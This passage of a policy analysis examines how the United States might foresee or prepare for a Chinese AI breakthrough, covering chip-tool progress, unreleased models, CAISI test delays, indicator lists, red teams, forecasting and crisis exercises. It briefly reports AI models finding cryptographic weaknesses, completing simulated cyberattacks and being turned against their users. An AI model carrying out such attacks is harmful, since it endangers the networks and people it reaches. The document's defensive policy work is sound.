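By October 2026 Chinese companies were talking openly about EUV. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own machines, according to *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026). The Shanghai company Langdao Silex then presented a light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that its output was only 15 watts and that mass production was three to five years away. Experts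 interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspected that such announcements served partly to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

China has made more progress with DUV. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Aishengna, a state-owned company without a website, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which focus light through a layer of water. Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

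Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use ASML's history as a baseline. ASML had early EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019. From this baseline, their starting estimates are the late 2030s for commercial-scale EUV in China and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. Other evidence, such as China's heavy state support, could change these estimates.

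American analysts were misled about the Soviet bomb because they relied on the pioneer's timetable. Like the Soviet Union then, China knows that the technology works and has inside knowledge of it, which comes from former ASML engineers. But the Soviets needed only a few bombs, whereas a chipmaker needs machines that print accurately on thousands of wafers. A prototype is therefore weaker evidence of success in chipmaking than in building a bomb.

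Even if the Shenzhen machine made chips by 2030, China would have to build more machines, manufacture the chips and fill computing centers with them. The United States could misjudge that date by years and still have warning before the machines affected the AI race.

### A model that stays in the laboratory

A developer can use a new model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the model is good at AI research, it can write code and run experiments that lead to a better model, which speeds up the work further. Outsiders who test only the developer's public products would underestimate its private capabilities by a growing margin.

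Leading developers already use their own models to write much of their code, which is the first step of this process. How far the process can reinforce itself is much less certain. Outsiders might notice that a company was moving chips from serving customers to research, publishing less, or releasing models in unusually quick succession. Each of these signs has a more ordinary explanation, such as a chip shortage or pressure from competitors. Clear evidence would probably come only from inside the company.

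Anthropic's employees used Claude Mythos Preview for about two months before the company announced it in April 2026, which is a mild example of an internal lead. Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, then in June released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

A foreign government could have predicted a better hacking model by extending the trend, but it would probably have got the date wrong. In its June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged the model to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. An informer at Anthropic, or a hacker inside its systems, could have reported the advance as early as February. Such access was plausible, since Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliable protection against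 the most capable state hackers. It is not publicly known whether any government had it.

Outsiders had even less information about the discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026. In a joint statement, the companies said that each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing unreleased models. They informed the US government before they told the public. They have not named the algorithms or described their methods.

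Rival governments' one public clue came on December 2, when the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Only the urgency was new, since American agencies had recommended the move for years because future quantum computers might break the older codes. A rival might also have reasoned that models strong at mathematics would eventually find flaws in codes, but it could not have known from that reasoning alone that they already had.

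The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The discovery may therefore have barely changed the balance of advantage. But if a Chinese laboratory had made it first, Beijing would have had a strong reason to keep it secret, as American officials did with Magic in 1941, and an analyst watching for new Chinese models would not have detected it.

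### New uses for existing models

A rival can also surprise others with an open-weight model that everyone already has. Pruet and colleagues explain that a model's abilities depend partly on how much computing it can use to reason. Many tasks that a model fails with little computing become possible with more. A government could test the model, find nothing alarming and still underestimate what someone with more chips could do with it.

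People may also take years to find the best uses of a technology. Factories first used electricity as a direct replacement for centralized mechanical power, and Pruet and colleagues think AI may be at a similar stage. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because their industry is constrained. That makes an unexpected Chinese application at least as plausible as an unexpected Chinese frontier model.

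Reuters examined more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The papers were public, but nobody had reported the pattern before. They are direct evidence of military experiments, which are a long way from a weapon that works in the field.

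The last step may leave no technical trace. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Russia was familiar with the drones but did not know about the plan.

### What China fears from American AI

Chinese researchers also worry about being surprised. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found a fear that American AI could make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). China has about 620 nuclear warheads and relies on enough of its missiles surviving a first strike to retaliate. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

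Such studies are imperfect evidence of what China's leaders believe, and military researchers in any country have reasons to stress the threats they study. The 90-second figure also covers only how fast Americans could decide, not whether they could find the missiles. But Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the newspaper that the government is deeply concerned about the risks. China has also dispersed its nuclear forces, built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts and, in July 2026, test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine.

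The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse realistically. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, the Chinese studies overestimate what American AI could do.

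An exaggerated fear can still be dangerous. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to overrate new military technologies early on. He argues that governments are more likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems if they doubt they could retaliate after an attack. A Chinese government that overestimated American AI might therefore automate its missile warning, which would make an accidental war more likely. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping recognized part of this danger in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

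American secrecy probably adds to China's uncertainty. Since Mythos Preview and the encryption findings, Chinese analysts have had good reason to assume that American companies have unrevealed capabilities, but they cannot tell how great those are. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period like this, in which neither side can judge the other's progress. She would prefer faster development if rivals could observe it. Brundage thinks speed itself makes companies careless about safety and governments more likely to strike first.

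### Could a short lead be decisive?

The argument that a lead would be decisive depends on AI speeding up AI research. Pruet and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and the scenario *AI 2027* for the argument that rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive one.

Suppose one country is six months ahead, and its newest model makes research five times as fast. By the time its rival has an equally good model, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar but much further behind in what its models can do. If each new model speeds up research further, the gap in capability keeps growing.

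The result depends on how much of the research AI can speed up. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, speeding up everything else tenfold makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. The same six-month lead would then be worth 11 months of ordinary progress. A country with few chips would face this limit sooner, so a Chinese laboratory would probably get less out of a self-improving model than an American one with the same idea.

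Faster research could also upset military plans. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in submarine detection tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made advances that would have taken a century at the old pace, while navies would still be taking delivery of submarines designed to stay hidden for decades. This would require experiments at sea to speed up along with the theory, which is doubtful.

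Forecasts of when such a takeoff might begin differ widely. In September 2025 Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. In the same collection Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage's warning that the balance could change within weeks or months is much more urgent on his timetable than on hers.

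### Copying, rediscovery and slow adoption

So far, ideas in AI have spread quickly, as when DeepSeek roughly matched o1 within months. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses separately, which suggests that other laboratories could find them too, especially now that they know such weaknesses exist. Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, according to scaling01's projection, though theft could shorten such a lead.

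Machines are much harder to copy than ideas. ASML produced its first EUV prototype in 2001 and still has no commercial competitor. A country that steals a model also needs chips to run it, and Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states just behind the leader. If a rival's breakthrough came from a clever method, the United States would therefore have an advantage, because it could copy the method and apply it to more chips.

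Armed forces may take longer to use a breakthrough than rivals take to copy it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well organizations absorb it, and compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Fearon similarly argues that even with a brilliant design for drone swarms, someone still has to build the factories, settle disputes between departments and train the troops. Horowitz also finds that militaries are often cautious about new technology.

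Fearon adds that even a large and lasting lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country with far better AI would face the same problem against China or Russia. This is a strong argument against the idea that the winner of an AI race could dictate terms. It applies less to conflicts over places such as Taiwan, where both sides might fight without using nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China seize territory there.

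The two arguments are easier to reconcile for particular uses of AI than for AI in general. A lead is valuable if the country that holds it can use it before others catch up. A new drone force takes years to build, so a lead of 11 months would be of little use, but hacking tools work as soon as someone runs them. Fearon himself makes an exception for a country that could disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own. He thinks this could greatly help its conventional forces, at least briefly. In codebreaking, the benefit can outlast the lead, because a government that has stored a rival's old messages can keep reading them after the rival changes its codes.

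## How can a government watch for a rival's AI breakthrough?

A government can watch for a rival's AI breakthrough by writing down the assumptions its plans depend on and deciding beforehand what evidence would show that each one is failing. Most of the evidence about Chinese AI is public, and US officials now test some new Chinese models within a week of release. They know much less about models that Chinese companies have not released.

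### Building an indicator list

An indicator list is a short table of observations that would count against an assumption. The official who draws it up states the assumption, lists what people would see if it were wrong, sets a threshold for each observation, and makes one person responsible for reporting any that crosses its threshold.

A government's observations have to test its assumption about what the rival needs. In 1973 Israel watched for the aircraft that, according to the Concept, Egypt needed before it could go to war. Watching for those aircraft could not reveal that Egypt was willing to attack without them. A US government that watches only for smuggled chips risks the same mistake, because it might not notice if Chinese engineers stopped needing those chips.

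The following list is for testing the assumption that the rival cannot reach the frontier without more advanced chips. The thresholds and assignments are illustrative. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

| Observation | Threshold for a report | Ordinary explanation to check | Who reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lag of the best Chinese model | Under three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by trend lines | Training aimed at the benchmarks | CAISI |
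| Unexplained saving in training compute | A factor of three | Undisclosed chips; distillation | An Energy Department laboratory |
| American engineers' tests of a published Chinese method | It halves their own computing needs | It works only on small models | The same laboratory |
| Price of using a strong Chinese model | Below what known methods should cost to run | Subsidies; a price war | Commerce Department |
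| Papers by a laboratory's senior researchers | Half of them publish nothing for six months | Secrecy rules; new jobs | ODNI |

How a threshold is defined can decide whether anyone raises an alarm. Kimi K3's lag was 1.2 to 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 6.1 months on Epoch's, so a rule to report any lag under three months would have triggered a report only on the first index. Because companies release models at irregular intervals, scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines.

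To calculate the unexplained saving, an analyst finds an American model of equal ability, divides its training compute by the Chinese model's, and divides the result by the saving that normal progress would have produced in the time between them. GPT-5 used almost seven times as much training compute as DeepSeek V4. Normal progress explains a factor of 2.5, which leaves an unexplained saving of about 2.7, just under the threshold.

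The size of the unexplained saving depends heavily on the American figure used for comparison. DeepSeek's V3 cost $5.6 million to train. If a comparable Anthropic model cost $30 million nine to twelve months earlier, in line with Dario Amodei's "few tens of millions", the unexplained saving was less than twofold. If the right comparison is the $78 million estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released seven months before V3, the saving was about sixfold. The government could resolve much of this uncertainty, and so judge Chinese progress better, by asking American companies for their real training figures in confidence.

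### Public evidence and its gaps

Papers and released models are the most useful evidence because outsiders can check them, but they depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish. The Wire China (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release. Such a ban would leave outsiders without new models to test. If a laboratory stopped publishing, they also could not tell from its silence whether it was hiding a breakthrough or merely obeying the rule.

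Company records can draw attention to a laboratory before it becomes famous. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* (February 2025) lists signs that analysts could have noticed earlier. A DeepSeek affiliate had received national "high-tech enterprise" status in 2020 and again in 2023, and DeepSeek's Beijing arm had helped draft a national data security standard. The company also advertised jobs with access to top computing clusters. The Cipher Brief adds that Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, ran China's largest program of computing vouchers for AI developers, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year.

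Most of these signs were too common to be useful. According to the Jamestown article, 13,191 companies in DeepSeek's home province had the high-tech label in 2023. A rarer sign was that High-Flyer, the trading firm behind DeepSeek, had invested more than a billion yuan (about $137 million) in two computing clusters by 2021. Few companies outside China's technology giants could have done that, so this sign should have narrowed the search far more than the label did.

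Procurement notices can show how quickly a rival's military is adopting an AI model, but they are weaker evidence of a breakthrough, because a secret program doesn't need to publish them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* draws on the Chinese military's procurement website to identify private companies that won contracts involving DeepSeek.

Records about chips, electricity and buildings have a similar limit. According to The Washington Times, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project traced the owners of an underwater computing center off Hainan and found ties to the Chinese military. The center could support about 7,000 conversations a second with assistants that run on DeepSeek's models. These findings do not show whether anyone was training a new model there. Chinese developers also use data centers abroad,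 as Just Security (2026) notes, so a count of chips inside China would miss some of their computing power.

### Researchers and secret sources

Officials can also consult people who build AI. Langan Riekhof and Lin think officials did this too rarely before R1. Part of the reason was procedural. The Cipher Brief reported in early 2025 that intelligence officers had to clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before approaching American companies, because their agencies treated such conversations as intelligence collection.

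However, American researchers do not necessarily know what Chinese laboratories are doing. Most of the DeepSeek researchers whom Amy Zegart traced had never trained abroad. Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions, but most of those had gone home (The Washington Times, 2025). American experts are therefore better at judging whether a result is plausible than at reporting what a Chinese team has achieved in private. Those who work for AI companies also have commercial reasons to stress or play down Chinese progress.

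Secret intelligence is the main way to learn about an unreleased model or an unannounced training run. A human source or an intercepted message can reveal a result before any product exists. But even a good source's report can mislead if circumstances change. Ashraf Marwan's account of Egypt's strategy was accurate, but it became misleading once Anwar Sadat dropped that strategy.

### How quickly CAISI tests Chinese models

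The most visible American monitoring is at CAISI, which had published five reports on Chinese models by mid-August 2026, according to Just Security.

| Model | Release | CAISI's report | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | About 7 days |
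| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |

Some of the delay comes after testing is finished. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 but released the results nine days later, the day after K3 came out. When the alarm over K3 began, CAISI had therefore not yet published its finding that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as an American model only four months older.

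A full evaluation covers hacking, programming, science and mathematics. CAISI also checks how easily an attacker can turn a model against its user and how often the model's answers repeat the Chinese government's positions. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it also measured adoption, and found that a month after release the model had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point. Download counts are among the few early measures of a surprise through diffusion.

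Faster reports are less thorough. UK AISI and CAISI tested only K3's hacking ability, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They estimated that ability overall from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also begun to publish estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On a set of 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 was closest to a Claude model 4.3 months older. Two governments that measure the same thing with different tests can catch each other's errors. Israel and the United States could not do this in 1973, when American analysts relied on the Israeli assessment.

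### A public assessment within 72 hours

In *Red Lines*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Remler calls on the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for evaluations of leading Chinese models, but Remler complains that Commerce had published only three, all weeks or months late. The first two were that late, but the report on DeepSeek V4 took only about a week.

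The deadline would apply to new model families and substantial upgrades from at least seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Commerce would announce which developers and systems it planned to test. Officials would receive any classified findings within 96 hours. CNAS wants Congress to give CAISI at least $10–20 million a year for this work. The Energy Department would run a secret program at its national laboratories to test Chinese models' abilities in military planning, hacking and weapons design. Commerce would also report on China's whole AI industry twice a year. The China AI Power Act, a House bill from November 2025, would require such a report annually.

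DeepSeek released R1 on a Monday, so an assessment due within 72 hours would have been ready by that Thursday, four days before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. Investors would have had an official comparison of R1 with OpenAI's o1 and perhaps an explanation of what the $5.6 million covered. The most exaggerated claims about K3 came in the first two days, so an assessment delivered on time could still have been too late to prevent them.

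A report published after a release can shorten the period in which officials have only the developer's claims and the headlines, but it can't warn them that the release is coming. CNAS's minimum list of tests also covers security holes and censorship, which have little to do with whether a model changes the balance of advantage. If CAISI has only three days, it should run the capability tests first.

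Remler also argues that governments pay too much attention to how far China is behind. A Chinese model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. He would therefore set thresholds for particular abilities, such as sustaining a certain kind of attack without human help. These thresholds suit an indicator list because testers can tell whether a model has crossed one without having to agree on how to measure a lag in months. A government still needs to measure the lag, because it also needs to know whether its rival can do something it cannot do itself.

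### Intelligence agencies and Congress

After DeepSeek released R1, an article in The Cipher Brief proposed expanding the ODNI's small office for economic security and emerging technology into a full center that could combine secret and public evidence and deal with companies on behalf of all the agencies. It also called for an annual public assessment of important technologies. The America First Policy Institute, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, suggests that even a small office extrapolating obvious trends could have foreseen the shortage of electricity for AI years earlier.

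AI has since become a higher priority for the agencies. It was a major theme of their annual threat assessment in March 2026, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment called China "the most capable competitor in this field", as The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports, and judged that Beijing wants to overtake the United States by 2030. That judgment is too general for anyone to tell from it which American assumption was failing.

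The House and Senate intelligence committees each approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 in the summer of 2026. The House version would write the post of chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies into law and pay for wider use of frontier models, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). It was unclear at the time whether anyone held the post. Agencies would also have to tell Congress how much money and staff they devote to open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material. Similar provisions were left out of the previous year's law.

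The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes several measures that would increase contact between intelligence agencies and AI developers. Intelligence officers could take fellowships at technology companies, and the National Security Agency would run a three-year trial of sharing threat information with frontier developers. The committee also favors faster security clearances for leading AI researchers. The director of national intelligence would have to analyze the risks of an AI technology export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed it.

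The Senate bill would also create a task force to coordinate warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but its AI provisions include no similar body for a Chinese AI breakthrough. Those provisions mostly cover the intelligence agencies' own use of AI and the protection of American developers, though the bill's classified annex may contain more. CAISI tests models and the agencies collect secret intelligence, but it is hard to find an official in the public record whose job is to combine their findings and report when an assumption has proved wrong.

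### Devil's advocates

An indicator list will not help if its readers explain away every entry, so governments have tried to build disagreement into their institutions. The best-known attempt is the unit that Israeli military intelligence set up after 1973 to argue against the prevailing view.

The unit still existed in October 2023 but was much weakened, and it did not prevent the surprise. Its failure does not show that the method is useless, because a neglected unit is a poor test of what a strong one could do. The unit's successes would also be hard to count, because if it corrected an estimate in time, there would be no disaster to investigate.

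Langan Riekhof and Lin propose placing a devil's advocate among policymakers instead of analysts. This person would press officials to consider unlikely events and, at a minimum, to have a contingency plan for each. This lowers the standard of proof, because an analyst who doubted the Concept had to persuade superiors that war was likely, whereas an adviser to policymakers needs only to show that a modest precaution is worth taking against an event with a probability of a few percent. The adviser would still need a leader who wanted to hear the argument, and Langan Riekhof and Lin offer no evidence of how well this has worked.

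### Engineers under the rival's constraints

A red team plays the opponent to find weaknesses in a plan. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest adapting the practice to technology by giving scientists and engineers the rival's constraints and asking them to build what the rival might want. For AI in 2023, that could have meant giving a good team about 2,000 H800s, which have slowed connections between chips, and asking it to train the best model it could.

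Such a team would produce evidence that reading can't supply. If it had found, before DeepSeek published V3, that better software made up for the slow connections, that result would have directly contradicted the belief that chips set a firm limit. The cost is modest compared with the intelligence budget. V3's successful run cost $5.6 million in chip time, and even the outside estimates of about $100 million for the whole effort are about an eighth of 1 percent of the $81.9 billion that the government requested for national intelligence in fiscal year 2027.

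If the team succeeds, the rival could succeed too, though it may not have tried. A failure is less informative, because the rival may have better engineers or a better idea. DuPont's engineers knew how hard it had been to build American plutonium plants, yet the company's president still overestimated how long the Soviets would need. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that red teams fail when the players know too little about the rival's culture and thinking and act as they themselves would. They therefore want to combine technical experts with specialists on the country, but they report no trial of the method on an AI problem.

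Leaders also have to allow the exercise. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, writes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that senior American officers refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. The air commanders in Hawaii had described one in writing that March.

### Forecasts that someone can score

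Forecasters must attach a probability and a date to their beliefs, so that others can check them. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, found that some people forecast consistently better than others, and that training and teamwork helped. Most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the results are weaker evidence about rare or distant breakthroughs.

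The usual score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A 20 percent forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. The score works badly for very rare events. If a breakthrough has a 2 percent chance each quarter, a forecaster who always answers "2 percent" will average 0.0196, while one who always answers "never" will average 0.02. The complacent forecaster, like Betts's Foreign Office researcher who was wrong only twice, looks almost as good as the accurate one.

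Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting smaller and more frequent steps, such as the next Chinese score on the Epoch index. Simple trend lines came within about two to four points of K3's score. They do worse at sudden jumps. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. Forecasting is therefore a good way to check whether progress is normal, and a large miss suggests that something has changed.

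Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are another source of forecasts, but an informed bet can reveal a secret. Federal News Network reports that a US soldier was charged with using classified information to win more than $400,000 by betting on the timing of the raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Both intelligence bills would ban such trading. The ban would protect operations, but it would also keep much of what the government knows about a rival's AI progress out of market prices.

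### Can AI do the watching?

Langan Riekhof and Lin hope AI will strengthen all of these methods. A model can generate more scenarios than a human team, run a war game many times, and search the results for patterns. It can do in minutes what would take people days or months, which would give decision makers more time to prepare.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, published in International Security, Brenner expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to eliminate strategic surprise. His main reason is that the necessary data are often missing, false or restricted by law and secrecy rules. In 1962, for example, a dispute in Washington over the risks of flying kept U-2 spy planes away from Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had not placed offensive missiles there, reasoning that Moscow had never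 done anything like it. Brenner thinks a system trained on past events would tend to make the same mistake.

He also argues that better analysis cannot change the mind of someone who refuses to reconsider, as Israel's intelligence chief showed in 1973. Political forecasting is harder than weather forecasting because governments react to one another's moves, while the weather does not change when people prepare for it.

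The argument from missing data is the strongest for a rival's AI program, because no software can find a test result that exists only inside a laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing. The argument about past events is weaker, since analysts can ask a model to argue for something unprecedented, and it was human analysts who misjudged Cuba. The comparison with weather is also less of a problem here than in diplomacy, because AI capabilities have followed fairly steady trends and a forecast of a rival's progress seldom causes the rival to stop.

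The two positions are closer than they sound, because Langan Riekhof and Lin also say that surprise cannot be eliminated. AI is most useful when there is more public evidence than analysts can read. Suppose a program had gone through the records of all 13,191 high-tech companies in DeepSeek's home province, too many for anyone to check, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them. A small team could have checked the resulting false leads, which would have numbered about 130.

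The same tools could create a new weakness. Brenner expects the AI systems of different agencies and rival states to compete and disagree, but warns that surprise would become more likely if the systems within one government reached a consensus. Agencies that all used the same model to read the same Chinese papers would share its errors, just as Israel's ministers in 1973 shared the errors of a single intelligence office. Agencies could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and having people check a sample of what the models discard.

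## How can a state prepare for an AI surprise it does not foresee?

A state can build defenses that don't depend on advance warning, and it can decide before a crisis who will act and on what evidence. It can do both without guessing which breakthrough will come. For example, governments began replacing the internet's encryption because they feared quantum computers, and the same work now protects against weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026.

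### Defenses that need no warning

Roberta Wohlstetter concluded from Pearl Harbor that governments must make plans that work despite uncertainty. Langan Riekhof and Lin apply the same idea to technology, citing the investor Warren Buffett's view that predicting trouble is no substitute for preparing for it.

For AI, the most urgent preparation is protection against hacking. A hospital can reduce the harm from any attack, whichever model wrote it, by keeping copies of its records offline, separating medical devices from office computers and training staff to work on paper for a few days. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack only on a network with no defenders, so basic monitoring might have stopped it.

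Such defenses have to work under pressure. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told executives in a joint statement that security controls were not enough unless they would hold up in a real incident (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August more than 100 companies wrote that hospitals, water plants and other organizations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

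Armed forces can protect themselves by not depending on any single system. Pruet and colleagues write that AI could make resilience, redundancy and varied ways of projecting power more important. If AI made submarines easy to find, a country that also had bombers and land-based missiles could still retaliate. The case for resilience is also economic. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent condition, so a country's gain from AI will depend on what remains after it has paid for accidents, misuse and disruption.

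A government also has to be able to test a rival's model within days of its release, and most of that ability must exist beforehand. Testers need benchmarks they have already run on American models, and they need enough chips. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up one byte, the weights alone fill the memory of 20 chips with 141 gigabytes each. An agency that starts buying chips on the day of the release will not be able to test the model within hours.

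### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that governments assemble a trusted team of experts, write response plans for particular technologies and rehearse them. They quote President Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". The real crisis will not match the plan, but officials who have worked through a plan know what resources they have and which decisions they will have to make.

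RAND has run the largest published series of AI crisis rehearsals. Players form a simulated Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that each scenario is both an emergency and a sign of where AI may be heading. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours. The sessions last two hours, so an average run had about 13 players.

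*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes capabilities to build in advance, including better biological surveillance and early warning, with playbooks for using them.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials, fifteen to twenty at a time, played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players could put pressure on its developer. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the players lost that leverage. A response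 plan that begins with a call to the developer would therefore fail against a model like K3 once its weights are public.

A dominant issue in all three sessions was when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. A government can settle this beforehand, for example with a rule that gives a named official emergency powers once attacks have closed a certain number of hospitals in a day. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) likewise advises policymakers to establish a framework for such decisions, even though nobody knows exactly what AI attackers will be able to do, or when.

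On July 21, 2026, five days after K3 came out, members of two House committees played the US government in an exercise set in the summer of 2027. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Using an AI agent lowers the risk that Americans playing China will act like Americans, but it keeps the opponent's behavior close to what China has done before. Including legislators was sensible, since most of Congress did not know in 1957 that Sputnik was coming.

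An exercise cannot contain a surprise that nobody has imagined, because somebody has to write the scenario. The reports record what people said in a game, and there is no evidence yet that players handle real crises better afterward. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a full-day exercise with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, urges governments to act immediately but calls its findings preliminary. Exercises may have a more modest, psychological benefit. One expert told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Spending two hours playing a cabinet member with no good options might narrow that belief gap.

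### Replacing the internet's encryption

Most secure internet connections begin with public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret even if someone is listening. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone has multiplied together. A large enough quantum computer, which would calculate with the quantum states of particles, could solve the most widely used of these problems, but nobody has built one. Post-quantum encryption relies on other problems, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently with a quantum computer.

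| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1994 | The mathematician Peter Shor shows how a quantum computer could break common public-key encryption |
| 2016 | The US standards agency, NIST, invites proposals for replacements |
| 2022 | The White House sets 2035 as the target for the federal government |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes its first post-quantum standards |
| June 2026 | An executive order moves the federal deadline to 2030 |
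| December 2, 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) urges operators of national security systems to speed up immediately |
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for those systems must use the new encryption |

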